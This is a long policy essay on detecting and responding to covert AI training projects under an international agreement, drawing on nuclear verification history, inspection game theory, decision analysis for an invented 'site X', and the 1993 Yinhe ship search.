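Raising the false-alarm rate from 1 to 5 per cent adds 20 wasted inspections, which cost 100 units, while the extra detections are worth only about 51. The best false-alarm rate on these figures is about 1.4 per cent. A covert project is 8.5 times as likely as a harmless site to produce a score at the corresponding alarm threshold. That ratio equals the odds against a violation, 499 to 1, multiplied by the cost of a wasted inspection divided by the gain from a useful one, 5/295.

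If an unanswered violation would do 10,000 units of harm instead of 1,000, the best false-alarm rate rises to about 8 per cent. Ministers who disagree about the danger of AI are therefore likely to disagree about how sensitive the alarm should be, even if they trust the same equipment.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose analysts examine the 26 or so flagged sites by another method, which also has a detection probability of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It will flag only about 1.2 of the harmless sites, and the probability that a site flagged by both methods is the real project rises to 39 per cent. However, requiring both methods to flag a site means catching only 81 per cent of real projects. And if the second method flags half the harmless sites that the first flagged, perhaps because both merely detect large data centres, the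 probability is only 6 per cent.

Officials could instead investigate any site that fails either check. If they ran both on all 500 sites, they would catch 99 per cent of real projects but raise about 49 false alarms. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, also prefer some unneeded inspections to missing a dangerous training run. Their method applies to cloud companies that report their customers' work to a regulator. It sets limits on a job's total computation, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines. If a job exceeds any one of these limits, the regulator treats it as possible AI training and may inspect it.

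This is sensible for the handful of cooperative companies it was meant for. It is harder to follow in a rival state, where each inspection may cause a quarrel and a treaty may limit their number, as the MIRI draft does to 20 a year. Inspectors who picked 20 of the 26 flagged sites at random would reach the real project about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 88 per cent if they picked the 20 with the highest scores. A government should therefore keep the scores as well as the list of flagged sites.

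### How nuclear inspectors set their numbers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes to make sure nobody diverts material to weapons, has had to set numerical values for these choices. It starts from the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in processing. It then estimates the conversion time, which is how long the state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The IAEA's 2001 glossary also set timeliness goals for how soon inspectors should detect a sudden diversion.

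| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

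The goals are less strict than they seem, because a state that had prepared everything else could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in ten days, and inspections are a month apart.

Inspectors can't measure every container, so they choose a detection probability and work out how many to check. In 2001 the usual levels were 90 per cent ("high") and 20 per cent ("low"), and the 2022 glossary adds a medium level of 50 per cent. The formula for the sample is

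n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of containers, β is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion, and D is the number of containers a state would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity. Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 1 kg of plutonium each, so that a state would need to empty eight. For a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the eight, inspectors must check 51 containers. For a 20 per cent chance, six are enough.

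The IAEA also fixes the false-alarm rate before it tests a plant's accounts, much as Neyman and Pearson recommended. Its 2001 glossary gives 5 per cent or less, and the 2022 edition mentions 1 per cent as an example. The agency keeps the rate low because inspectors have to investigate every discrepancy. How often they miss a real loss then depends on how precise their instruments are. If a plant's accounts have a measurement error of 2 kg (one standard deviation), a test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate will detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium about 95 per cent of the time. If the error is 8 kg, as it might be at a very large plant, the figure falls to 9 per cent.

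For AI, a compute threshold could serve as the significant quantity, but timeliness would be much harder. No inspection schedule could catch a seven-hour run at site X, whereas monthly checks would be enough for a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored.

The nuclear record also shows that a sensitive monitoring system can miss violations if it looks in the wrong places. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the early safeguards system concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. A 90 per cent detection probability inside a declared plant does not help find a secret one. Baker knows of no major failure in the strongest later systems. That is encouraging, but states made few known attempts to cheat them, and nobody can count undetected violations.

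American officials have used a looser standard than the IAEA's percentages. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, said that a treaty is effectively verifiable if the United States can detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Small violations may then go unnoticed. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, similarly held that even a complete test ban could be worthwhile if its benefits outweighed the importance of any tests that escaped detection. A monitoring system that met this standard could miss a secret run that only reproduced a model anyone can download, but not one that gave a rival a decisive lead.

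### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Their instruments could detect many underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to inspect some of the doubtful events. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. In an August 2026 article for the defence website War on the Rocks, Mark Daley argues that both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

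Both sides had already compromised. The Americans had once demanded about 20 inspections. Khrushchev had agreed to two or three after earlier talks in which Soviet diplomats believed Washington would settle for about that number, although the Americans denied having offered it. Khrushchev also thought inspectors would spy. The negotiators never settled how the inspections would work either, so agreeing on five would not necessarily have produced a treaty. Later that year the two countries and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections.

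Whether the difference between three and seven inspections mattered depends on how a state would cheat. Suppose that seismologists could not explain 20 events a year and that inspectors visited some at random. If one event were a secret test, three inspections would find it 15 per cent of the time and seven would find it 35 per cent of the time. If the state needed five tests to develop a weapon, the chances of catching at least one would be 60 and 92 per cent. But if there were 100 unexplained events and one test, the chances would be only 3 and 7 per cent. In that case, better seismology could have helped both governments more than four extra inspections.

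Seismologists got better at telling earthquakes from nuclear tests. By 1988, according to the study's *Executive Summary*, they could classify over 90 per cent of seismic events in the Soviet Union as earthquakes simply because the events were too deep or in implausible places for a nuclear test.

### The argument over 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about 11 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismologists outside the Soviet Union could easily detect explosions of that size and identify them as nuclear, so the dispute was about how large they were.

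An explosion's yield is its explosive power. Seismologists estimate it from the magnitude of the shock waves, using a formula of the form

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield).

They had worked out a and b mainly from American and French tests and calibrated them for the Nevada test site. The hot and perhaps partly molten rock below Nevada absorbs much of a shock wave, while the cold, solid rock below the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it strongly. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looks larger than an equal one in Nevada. If b is 0.75 and the geology adds 0.3 to the magnitude, an uncorrected formula overstates the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or 2.5. A legal test of 150 kilotons would appear to be about 380. (Those two figures are illustrative, and experts argued over the size of the correction.)

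In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The *Executive Summary* disagreed, based on the same record. Of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974, about 10 had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. Measurement errors alone could explain this, since about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons should appear slightly larger. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed false claims of Soviet cheating on the neglect of geology.

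The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* made the opposite case. It called any correction for geology at best an educated guess, but argued that analysts could compare Soviet tests at the same site very accurately, and that the pattern there strongly suggested violations. Such a comparison could show which tests were larger than others, but analysts would need to know the true yield of at least one of them to tell whether the largest was 150 or 300 kilotons.

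Officials at the time often described the seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of true yields lay between half and double the estimate. With the alarm level set at the legal limit of 150 kilotons, half of all tests at that limit would look like violations. Raising the alarm level to 300 kilotons would cut that to 2.5 per cent, but half of all 300-kiloton tests would not trigger the alarm. If the estimates were accurate to within a factor of 1.3, an alarm level of 195 kilotons would give the same 2.5 per cent false-alarm rate and catch nearly every 300-kiloton test.

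The United States could reduce the uncertainty in its estimates of the size of Soviet tests from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.3 in two ways. The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX, a method that measures the shock wave by recording how quickly it crushes a cable in a hole near the bomb. This required American staff and equipment at Soviet tests. Seismologists could instead combine several methods. Combining three independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of 2, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. But it doesn't remove errors that all the methods share, such as those caused by the difference between the rocks of Nevada and Kazakhstan. To correct those errors, seismologists had to calibrate the Soviet site with explosions of known size.

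Politics also affected how much accuracy officials demanded. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that the standard for adequate accuracy had changed, apparently depending on which monitoring systems officials found attractive. Because the rock under Nevada differs from the rock under the Soviet test site, the Soviet Union could have been wrongly accused of cheating for years. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 the treaty came into force with a new protocol on measuring tests.

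### Measuring a training run

*Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* divides monitoring into three steps: detecting an event, identifying it as an explosion and estimating its yield. The paper calls the first two easy for a 150-kiloton limit and the third "remarkably contentious". To monitor a compute threshold, analysts similarly have to find the cluster, establish that it is training a model, and estimate how much computation the run has used. Identification is much harder than it was for large nuclear tests, because lawful work leaves the same traces as training.

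Estimating a training run's total computation could prove as contentious as estimating yields. Suppose a country has agreed not to train above 10²⁴ FLOP, and power records suggest that 1,000 H100s trained a model for 29 days. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed for site X, the run used almost exactly 10²⁴ FLOP. The run would have been legal at 30 per cent efficiency, using 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, but would have broken the rule at 50 per cent, using 1.25 × 10²⁴. An H100 can also do about twice as many operations per second with less precise numbers, so negotiators would have to agree on how to count those operations.

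Analysts could repeat the Nevada mistake by calibrating their estimates on American clusters. If the rival's engineers routinely got more or less out of each chip, every estimate would be wrong in the same direction, and collecting more power records would not help. A calibration test might help, in which the rival trained a model of known size in an ordinary data centre while foreign experts measured how much power the training used. This would be less intrusive than examining a secret model, but it would still reveal how efficient the rival's engineers were.

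None of this would matter much for site X. If it trained a single model for a whole day, it would use more than three times the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would be over the limit even if the estimate were twice the true figure. Smaller clusters running for weeks would be harder to judge.

### When the rival knows the alarm level

So far the violation has been a fixed fact that monitoring either finds or misses. Earthquakes don't care how many seismometers there are, but a government deciding whether to cheat will consider its chances. Game theorists study this as an inspection game, a field that Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir surveyed in 2002. In a simple version, a state gains g if its violation stays secret, loses b if inspectors find it, and gets nothing if it complies. Cheating pays only if the probability of discovery is below

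g / (g + b).

Suppose a rival gains 100 from a covert AI project if it stays secret and loses 50 if inspectors find it. The probability of discovery must then be at least 67 per cent to deter the rival. In the screening example, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent gives a detection probability of 73 per cent, but an alarm only leads to an inspection. If inspectors recognise a real project 80 per cent of the time, as assumed earlier for site X, the chance of discovery is 58 per cent and the rival would cheat. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the chance is 72 per cent and the rival would comply. The higher rate looked worse when the violation was certain to happen, but preventing the violation could justify the 20 extra wasted inspections.

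If the rival expects to gain 1,000 from the project, no alarm level will deter it. Deterrence would require a 95 per cent chance of discovery, but inspectors overlook a fifth of real projects even when they visit them, so the chance cannot exceed 80 per cent. The government would need better inspections or a heavier penalty. At the 72 per cent chance of discovery, the penalty would have to be at least 389. This is a serious problem for AI agreements, because a state that believes AI will bring lasting dominance may value a successful violation very highly. The Office of Technology Assessment compares cheating to crossing a frozen river, where how thin the ice must be to stop someone depends on what lies on the other side and how deep the water is.

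Punishing a country for alarms alone would not deter it from starting a covert project. With 500 sites and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, an honest country would set off 25 alarms and a country with one covert project would set off about 26. If both were sanctioned, complying would bring no advantage, so the penalty has to depend on what inspectors confirm.

If deterrence works and nobody cheats, every alarm is false. Ministers may then conclude that the system is useless and cut its budget, which makes cheating worthwhile again. In a simple game-theoretic model where neither side commits to a strategy in advance, there is no stable outcome in which inspectors always check or the other state always complies. Both sides act partly at random, and some violations occur. An inspecting government can do better by announcing how often it will inspect and sticking to that rate, which is one reason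 to settle the rules before a crisis.

The rival can't safely exploit random errors either. Suppose it secretly tested at 200 kilotons, above the treaty's limit of 150, while the other side set its alarm level at 300 and could estimate yields to within a factor of two. Each test would have a 13 per cent chance of setting off the alarm, and over ten tests there would be a 74 per cent chance that at least one would. But if the rival knew of a systematic error, such as its own geology making explosions look smaller, it could cheat every time.

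### What better monitoring gives away

Collecting better evidence may expose the inspected state's secrets. Daley examines this problem in War on the Rocks by imagining an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To check a declaration, monitors might want to know how many chips a cluster has, how the chips connect and how busy they are. They could also learn from the same data how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites support military work and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

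Some technologies are easier to monitor than others. Daley cites Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos with biotechnology. Satellites can count silos, but a fermenter may be producing beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and inspectors who go inside may see commercial secrets. An AI cluster is large and visible like a silo, but one building can serve businesses, researchers and spies at once.

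Daley mainly argues that solving one of these problems can worsen another. AI can help analysts detect a forbidden run in monitoring data, but it can also help them extract secrets from the same data, including data they stored years earlier. If a government releases less data to protect itself, domestic opponents of the agreement can use the added uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks. The dispute over CORRTEX developed in much the same way. Daley proposes designing monitoring to reveal little beyond whether a state complies, and to let the state check what the monitors collected and kept. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government.

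Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today but probably could after about five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would put verification hardware in data centres and have a jointly checked facility analyse the results without revealing secrets. They also assume that every tool has weaknesses and that inspectors will need to combine several.

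*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) cautions that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political and that the same will probably be true of AI. It also warns against designing verification around the worst imaginable case. A government that fears superintelligence will find that advice difficult to follow, but the 1963 talks show how demanding more certainty can leave a government with no inspections at all.

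It may be better to start with a modest system and improve it. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The 1988 *Executive Summary* proposed beginning a test ban with a limit of 10 kilotons, which seismologists could already monitor well, and lowering it as they gained experience. An AI agreement could begin with a high compute threshold, but there would be less time to improve the monitoring. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in just over four years, and monitors would have to find training runs a hundredth of the size.

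## Acting now or waiting for more evidence

When monitoring flags a site, a government can respond at once or spend weeks or months collecting more evidence. Waiting makes a mistaken response less likely, but it also lets any covert AI project there continue. Decision theorists compare these options by estimating the value of information, which is how much better a government can expect to do if it sees the evidence before choosing. Evidence has value in this sense only if it could change the choice, and it is worth waiting for only if the expected improvement exceeds the harm from the delay.

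### Two more months on site X

Suppose the analysts put the probability of a violation at the invented site X at 38 per cent. (The costs and test results below are invented too.) With the original costs, sanctions gain 440 units if there is a violation and lose 60 if there isn't, so imposing them now is worth

0.38 × 440 − 0.62 × 60 = 130 units.

An inspection would be worth 109 units, and a strike would lose 106.

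Now suppose that two more months of collection would give a positive result 80 per cent of the time if the suspicion is true and 5 per cent of the time if it is false. A positive result would raise the probability to about 91 per cent, where a strike is the best response. A negative one would lower it to about 11 per cent, where an inspection is best. There is a 30.4 per cent chance of a violation and a positive result (0.38 × 0.8), and the other three combinations follow in the same way. Choosing the best response after each result is worth

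0.304 × 700 − 0.031 × 600 + 0.076 × 295 − 0.589 × 5 = 214 units.

The evidence therefore improves the outcome by 84 units on average. Delay does harm only if the violation is real, which is 38 per cent of the time, so waiting is better unless the delay would do more than 84/0.38, or about 220, units of harm in that case. Even perfect evidence would improve the outcome by only 136 units, so no investigation could justify a delay that would do more than about 358 units of harm if the violation were real.

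Ministers who disagree about the costs will also disagree about whether to wait. This table gives the value of the same two months of evidence under different assumptions, starting from 38 per cent each time.

| View of the costs | Best response now | Value of the evidence | Highest acceptable cost of delay if the violation is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation costs 1,000, no risk of war | Sanctions | 84 | 220 |
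| The same, but a strike is impossible | Sanctions | 21 | 56 |
| Violation costs 10,000, no risk of war | Strike | 25 | 65 |
| Violation costs 10,000, strike risks war (5,400) | Sanctions | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the minister would impose sanctions at 11 per cent as well as at 91, so waiting would only postpone them. In the third row, the minister would bomb site X today and would accept a delay only if the harm from waiting was less than 1 per cent of the harm from the violation. Most of the 84 units in the first row come from the chance to strike after a positive result. A government that has privately ruled out a strike should therefore not spend long looking for proof it would need only for a strike.

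The type of evidence matters as well. Another satellite pass over the cooling towers would only confirm that site X is a data centre, which the analysts already believe. A report that could only move the probability to between 30 and 60 per cent would also be worthless under the original costs, because sanctions are the best choice throughout that range. Baker and colleagues expect satellite images and open sources to be especially useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites, since inspectors can check what the images appear to show.

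### Test, treat or do nothing

Doctors face the same choice when a test is slow or dangerous. In Pauker and Kassirer's model, a doctor should test first only when the probability of disease is in a middle range, and that range narrows as the test becomes more harmful to the patient. For a government, the main harm from gathering more evidence is usually the delay.

To see the three bands at site X, suppose sanctions are the only available response and the test is the same two months of collection. Without the test, the government should impose sanctions if it thinks the probability of secret AI development there is above 12 per cent.

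| Cost of delay if the violation is real | Do nothing | Collect first | Impose sanctions at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.8% | 0.8–39% | above 39% |
| 100 | below 1.2% | 1.2–23% | above 23% |
| 300 | below 5.5% | 5.5–13% | above 13% |

If delay causes a loss of more than 330 units, there is no range of probabilities in which the government should wait, and it should act only if the probability of secret development is above 12 per cent. If the test causes no loss, the government should wait for the result even at some probabilities where it would otherwise act immediately.

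An inspection is both a test and a response, because it may find the forbidden run and may also make the owners stop or hide their work. This example assumes that an inspection of site X has the same error rates as the two months of collection, that it causes a loss of 5 units, and that a visit that misses a real project still averts the usual loss of 300. If the government strikes after an alarm and does nothing more after a clean result, the inspection is worth about 212 units. This is almost as much as two months of collection, and inspectors could finish in days.

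But an inspection warns the owners, who may copy the model elsewhere before anyone can attack. If that made a strike pointless, an inspection followed by sanctions would still be worth about 150 units, compared with 130 for sanctions alone. However, if owners who fooled the inspectors carried on undisturbed, its value would fall to 127. So inspecting first looks better at 38 per cent, but not by much unless a later strike remains possible.

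All this assumes that the inspectors get in. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models a country that can either demand that an enemy open its facilities or carry out a pinpoint strike if imperfect intelligence points to a bomb. Negotiating access can add months of delay, as it did before American inspectors visited a suspected North Korean site in 1999.

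### Preventive war on incomplete intelligence

Political scientists have built formal models of the same dilemma for nuclear weapons. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016), one state works on a bomb while another watches with imperfect intelligence and can attack at any time. A chapter of *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012), written with Bas, gives an earlier version of the model with the steps in full.

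The builder has to master two stages, such as enriching uranium and then making a working weapon, and its success at each is random. In every period the observer either receives a true report of the stage the builder has reached or hears nothing. A war ends the programme for good. If the builder completes both stages before a war, everyone finds out at once, for example from a test explosion, and the observer has to make larger concessions from then on.

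Once the observer knows that the builder is in the last stage, and no agreement is in force, it attacks if

[δλ / (1 − δ)] × (shift in power − total cost of war) > 1 − w + c.

Here λ is the builder's chance of finishing in the next period, and δ is how much the next period counts compared with this one. The observer's chance of winning a war today is w, and c is what the war would cost it. The shift in power is how far w would fall if the builder got the bomb. Costs are measured as shares of what the two states are disputing. The right-hand side is what the observer gives up by fighting now instead of taking everything peacefully while the builder is still weak.

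Suppose that δ is 0.97, that the bomb would cut the observer's chance of winning a war from 80 to 60 per cent, and that war would cost each side 3 per cent of the stakes. If the builder has a 20 per cent chance of finishing each year, the left side is 0.91 and the right side is 0.23, so the observer attacks. If the chance is 4 per cent, the left side falls to 0.18 and the observer tolerates the programme. The speed of the project can therefore determine whether the observer attacks, even when the weapon and the cost of fighting stay the same.

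The observer may also attack without knowing which stage the builder has reached. If the builder has a 30 per cent chance of mastering the first stage each year and a 10 per cent chance of mastering the second, the probability that it has reached the second stage is 47 per cent after two years without news and 77 per cent after five. If the second stage is instead the easier one, with a 50 per cent chance each year while the first is still 30 per cent, the probability never rises above 43 per cent. As the probability rises, the observer may decide that it can't wait for confirmation. Coe calls the resulting war "mistaken" if the builder wanted a bomb but was still in the first stage.

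Better monitoring makes the observer more patient, which reduces mistaken wars. But Bas and Coe also find that improving intelligence or slowing a programme can make the builder more likely to get the bomb. In Coe's simulations, small improvements to poor intelligence had this effect because the observer waited longer, hoping for a new report. Export controls that slowed a covert AI project only slightly might similarly lead a government to wait too long.

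These results apply only partly to site X. In the Bas and Coe model, the observer knows that the builder is trying, so years without a report mean the work has probably advanced. At site X, the government doesn't know whether there is a project, and a lack of reports may mean there is nothing to find. The observer in the model also never receives a false report of the builder's stage. Coe notes that including false reports in the model would make mistaken wars more likely.

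AI also has no equivalent of a nuclear test explosion. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a missile launch, and that each nuclear power knows its rival can see one. A warning about dangerous AI would more likely come from a panel of experts who disagree. A finished model could stay secret for months, so a government might keep waiting after its chance to act had passed. War would not reliably end the programme, because the model's weights might survive on a disk elsewhere.

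In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro model uncertainty about whether a weapons programme exists. A state chooses whether to arm, and its adversary may fail to notice. If arming were always visible, the threat of attack would deter it and there would be peace. Because arming can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to finish its weapons before its adversary finds out, and the adversary may attack without conclusive evidence. In *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), Bas and Coe note that in models of this kind, as in the inspection game, both sides can act partly at random.

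Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely a state is to launch them against countries that are not arming. The observer's threshold for a strike helps explain why. If the rival cheats just often enough to leave the observer undecided about striking, the probability of a violation after ambiguous evidence equals that threshold. At a threshold of 67.5 per cent, about a third of the strikes hit harmless sites. If better weapons lower the threshold to 50 per cent, half do. However, an earlier version of the model gave the rival only one attempt at arming, so unlike the Bas and Coe model, it can't show how suspicion builds up over months of watching.

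Both models assume that governments know how much power the new weapon would shift. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, preventive war is more likely when the expected shift is large, probable and lasting, and all three are in doubt for AI. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, states can't count AI as they count planes or missiles, and their estimates of what it can do are often badly wrong. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that rivals of the United States may doubt whether AI can give a decisive advantage, whether the United States is about to gain one and whether it would use it to threaten their survival. They may also expect to catch up later. Each doubt strengthens the case for waiting. But according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a nuclear power might still risk war if a rival's leading AIs were clearly improving themselves very quickly.

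### How fast a hidden project could move

President Truman did nothing to stop the Soviet nuclear programme. *Arms Diffusion and War* attributes this partly to an American belief that the Soviet Union would need a long time to build a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949. An official who underestimates how fast a rival's project is moving will also underestimate the danger of waiting.

Suppose that once the owners of site X finish a dangerous model, no response can avert any of the harm. If the government waits two months and then responds as before, it can expect to avert 780 of the 1,000 units when the violation is real (0.8 × 900 + 0.2 × 300). The expected loss from waiting is therefore 780 multiplied by the chance that the owners finish during those two months. It reaches the limit of 220 when that chance is 28 per cent, or about 15 per cent a month, which means the project needs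 another six or seven months on average.

If the project needed three more years on average, with the same chance of finishing each month, the expected loss from waiting two months would be only about 43 units. If it needed three months, the loss would be about 430. The minister in the earlier table who put the harm at 10,000 and saw no risk of war would find even the three-year project too fast to justify waiting, because that minister's break-even chance of completion is below 1 per cent.

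Recent progress in AI suggests that governments have less time to wait for evidence. In the first half of 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that AI coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. One of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had thought that fully automating coding would require models that could complete three-year tasks with 80 per cent reliability. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered the requirement to one-year tasks. Automated coding could help a small secret team do the work of a large one. Site X could also perform 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two months, 20 times the 10²⁵ FLOP that few models had passed by 2025.

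Yet the same group expects covert projects to move slowly under its Plan A. It argues that computing power drives AI progress and that a hidden project would have very little of it. In the version of the scenario that includes a covert project, that project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while roughly 100 million of the world's 200 million do AI research. The hidden project has about one two-hundredth of the open world's research computing. If progress were simply proportional to computing power, it would take a year to achieve what everyone else achieved in two days.

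Progress is surely not that proportional, since a covert project can copy published ideas and start from models that anyone can download. It is also not slow by today's standards. At the efficiency assumed for site X, 500,000 H100s could perform 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, about 600 times 10²⁵. Progress is slow only if the next dangerous step needs far more computation than that. The group itself would worry much more about covert projects if an agreement began after AI had taken over most coding.

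The advantage a hidden cluster gives its owner also depends on how many chips other countries are running. A cluster of 100,000 chips gives little advantage while other countries run 200 million, but it could put its owner in the lead if they have shut theirs down under a strict treaty.

The main objection is that covert projects can get algorithmic ideas more easily than chips, which have to be smuggled, because an idea can leak in an email or appear in a public paper. Plan A would make AI research transparent to everyone, which would help outsiders spot dangers but would also inform covert projects. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an example from the scenario, in which a Chinese company in 2031 gets promising results with models that keep learning on the job, and people elsewhere quickly notice. The scenario calls such a breakthrough "a huge gift" to any covert projects.

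Plan A therefore tries to hold back algorithmic progress and lets open projects advance mainly by adding chips, which a covert project can't easily do. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic also wanted to restrict what researchers may publish, pointing out that Google published the research behind today's language models. A defender of the plan replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another participant noted that if the American and Chinese governments both knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret. Even a publication ban might fail, because a covert team could rediscover a forbidden method.

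Governments would need a way to check compliance with such restrictions. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods, including some for finding or preventing covert projects, and ranks them by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks. None of the methods can prove that an idea has not already spread.

The objection weakens the case for waiting at site X, but how much depends on the chance of a leak. Suppose the project needs three years on average without a leaked algorithm and three months with one. Under the original costs, acting at once would be better than waiting two months only if ministers put the chance that the owners have the algorithm at about 45 per cent or more. That is a very high probability for a breakthrough nobody has reported, though it would be less far-fetched after a real advance like the one in the scenario.

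Waiting for years is riskier than waiting for months, because the evidence may become harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. Since a given capability is also estimated to need a third as much computation each year, the power needed to train a model as capable as today's would fall almost fivefold annually. A training run that takes site X's 130 megawatts now would need about 27 next year and 6 the year after, below the size that satellites reliably reveal.

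Two things could offset this. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments stopped new chips from reaching unmonitored buyers, they would need to find hidden chips only once, when an agreement began. Inspection technology may also improve. In the Plan A scenario, governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project remains, thanks to better lie detectors and data-centre checks that protect the centres' secrets.

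### Holding measures

A government may be able to reduce the harm from delay by using a holding measure, which slows a suspected project while analysts collect evidence. Officials can reverse the measure if the suspicion fades. The government could suspend exports of spare parts and new chips to site X for two months. It could also ask the host state to preserve the site's computer logs, or to pause the largest computing jobs until inspectors arrive.

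Suppose that two months of delay would do 300 units of harm if the violation were real. Waiting would then be worth 214 − 0.38 × 300, or about 100 units, so the government should impose full sanctions now, which would be worth 130. If a temporary export freeze did 10 units of harm whether or not the violation were real, but reduced the harm from delay to 100, waiting would be worth 214 − 10 − 0.38 × 100, or about 166. The government should then impose the freeze and wait for the evidence.

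Paying the owner to pause might work better than a freeze, since site X already has its chips. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, two months' compensation would be about $290 million, a tenth of what the chips cost. An honest cloud company might accept, although its customers would need somewhere else to run their work. An owner hiding a forbidden run might also accept, then use the pause to move the weights, so the agreement would have to let monitors watch what left the building.

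Holding measures are easiest to use when both governments have agreed on them beforehand. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for having no such intermediate steps. Under the plan, each country could destroy the other's computing power but would lose its own as a result, and the two have no procedure for settling a dispute before it reaches that point. A reply from the scenario's side defended handling disputes case by case and invited better proposals. That approach might suit a slow argument about safety research, but a government that had found something like site X would have to invent its holding measures during a crisis, while the chips kept running.

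## Past decisions on suspected secret programmes

Governments have responded to suspected secret weapons programmes for decades. Official inquiries and later confessions make it possible to compare what analysts believed with what existed. In several cases, a mistake in one crisis influenced the decision in the next.

### The Yinhe: a search that found toys

In July 1993 American intelligence agencies concluded that the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship, was carrying two ingredients of poison gas to Iran. "We thought this was solid gold intelligence," recalled John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, in an interview excerpted in *Spy vs Spy* (van Heijst, 2018). The report reached President Clinton's daily briefing, and his national security adviser was reportedly planning to stop the ship at sea.

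Some officials wondered whether China was setting them up. The CIA worried that the Chinese would get rid of the evidence if Washington told Beijing too early. Diplomats therefore first asked a general question about whether Chinese law allowed such exports to Iran, and made the accusation only after the ship had left China. In Singapore, customs officers confirmed from the cargo list that the suspect container existed, but they could not check what was in it because the crew had stacked the containers too tightly to open it.

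China denied the allegations and made the dispute public in August. After weeks of argument, it agreed to a search in the Saudi port of Dammam, with American officials present. The suspect container held toys and ballpoint pens. The State Department then admitted that a search of all 600 containers had found neither chemical, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. The newspaper's *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reported that China demanded an apology and $13 million in damages. The Americans would only call the incident unfortunate.

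The State Department said the information had come from "a number of credible sources". According to a press report quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2008), all of them were wrong, which would be surprising if they had been independent. Some American officials continued to believe that the chemicals had been on board and that the crew had unloaded or dumped them. Hua Di, a Chinese missile specialist at Stanford, told the Stanford University News Service that the Chinese had removed the chemicals before the ship left and had assumed that the American agent would report the change. If so, the intelligence was right at first and then went out of date. A report about a data centre could go out of date in the same way, because the owner can change what the chips are doing within minutes.

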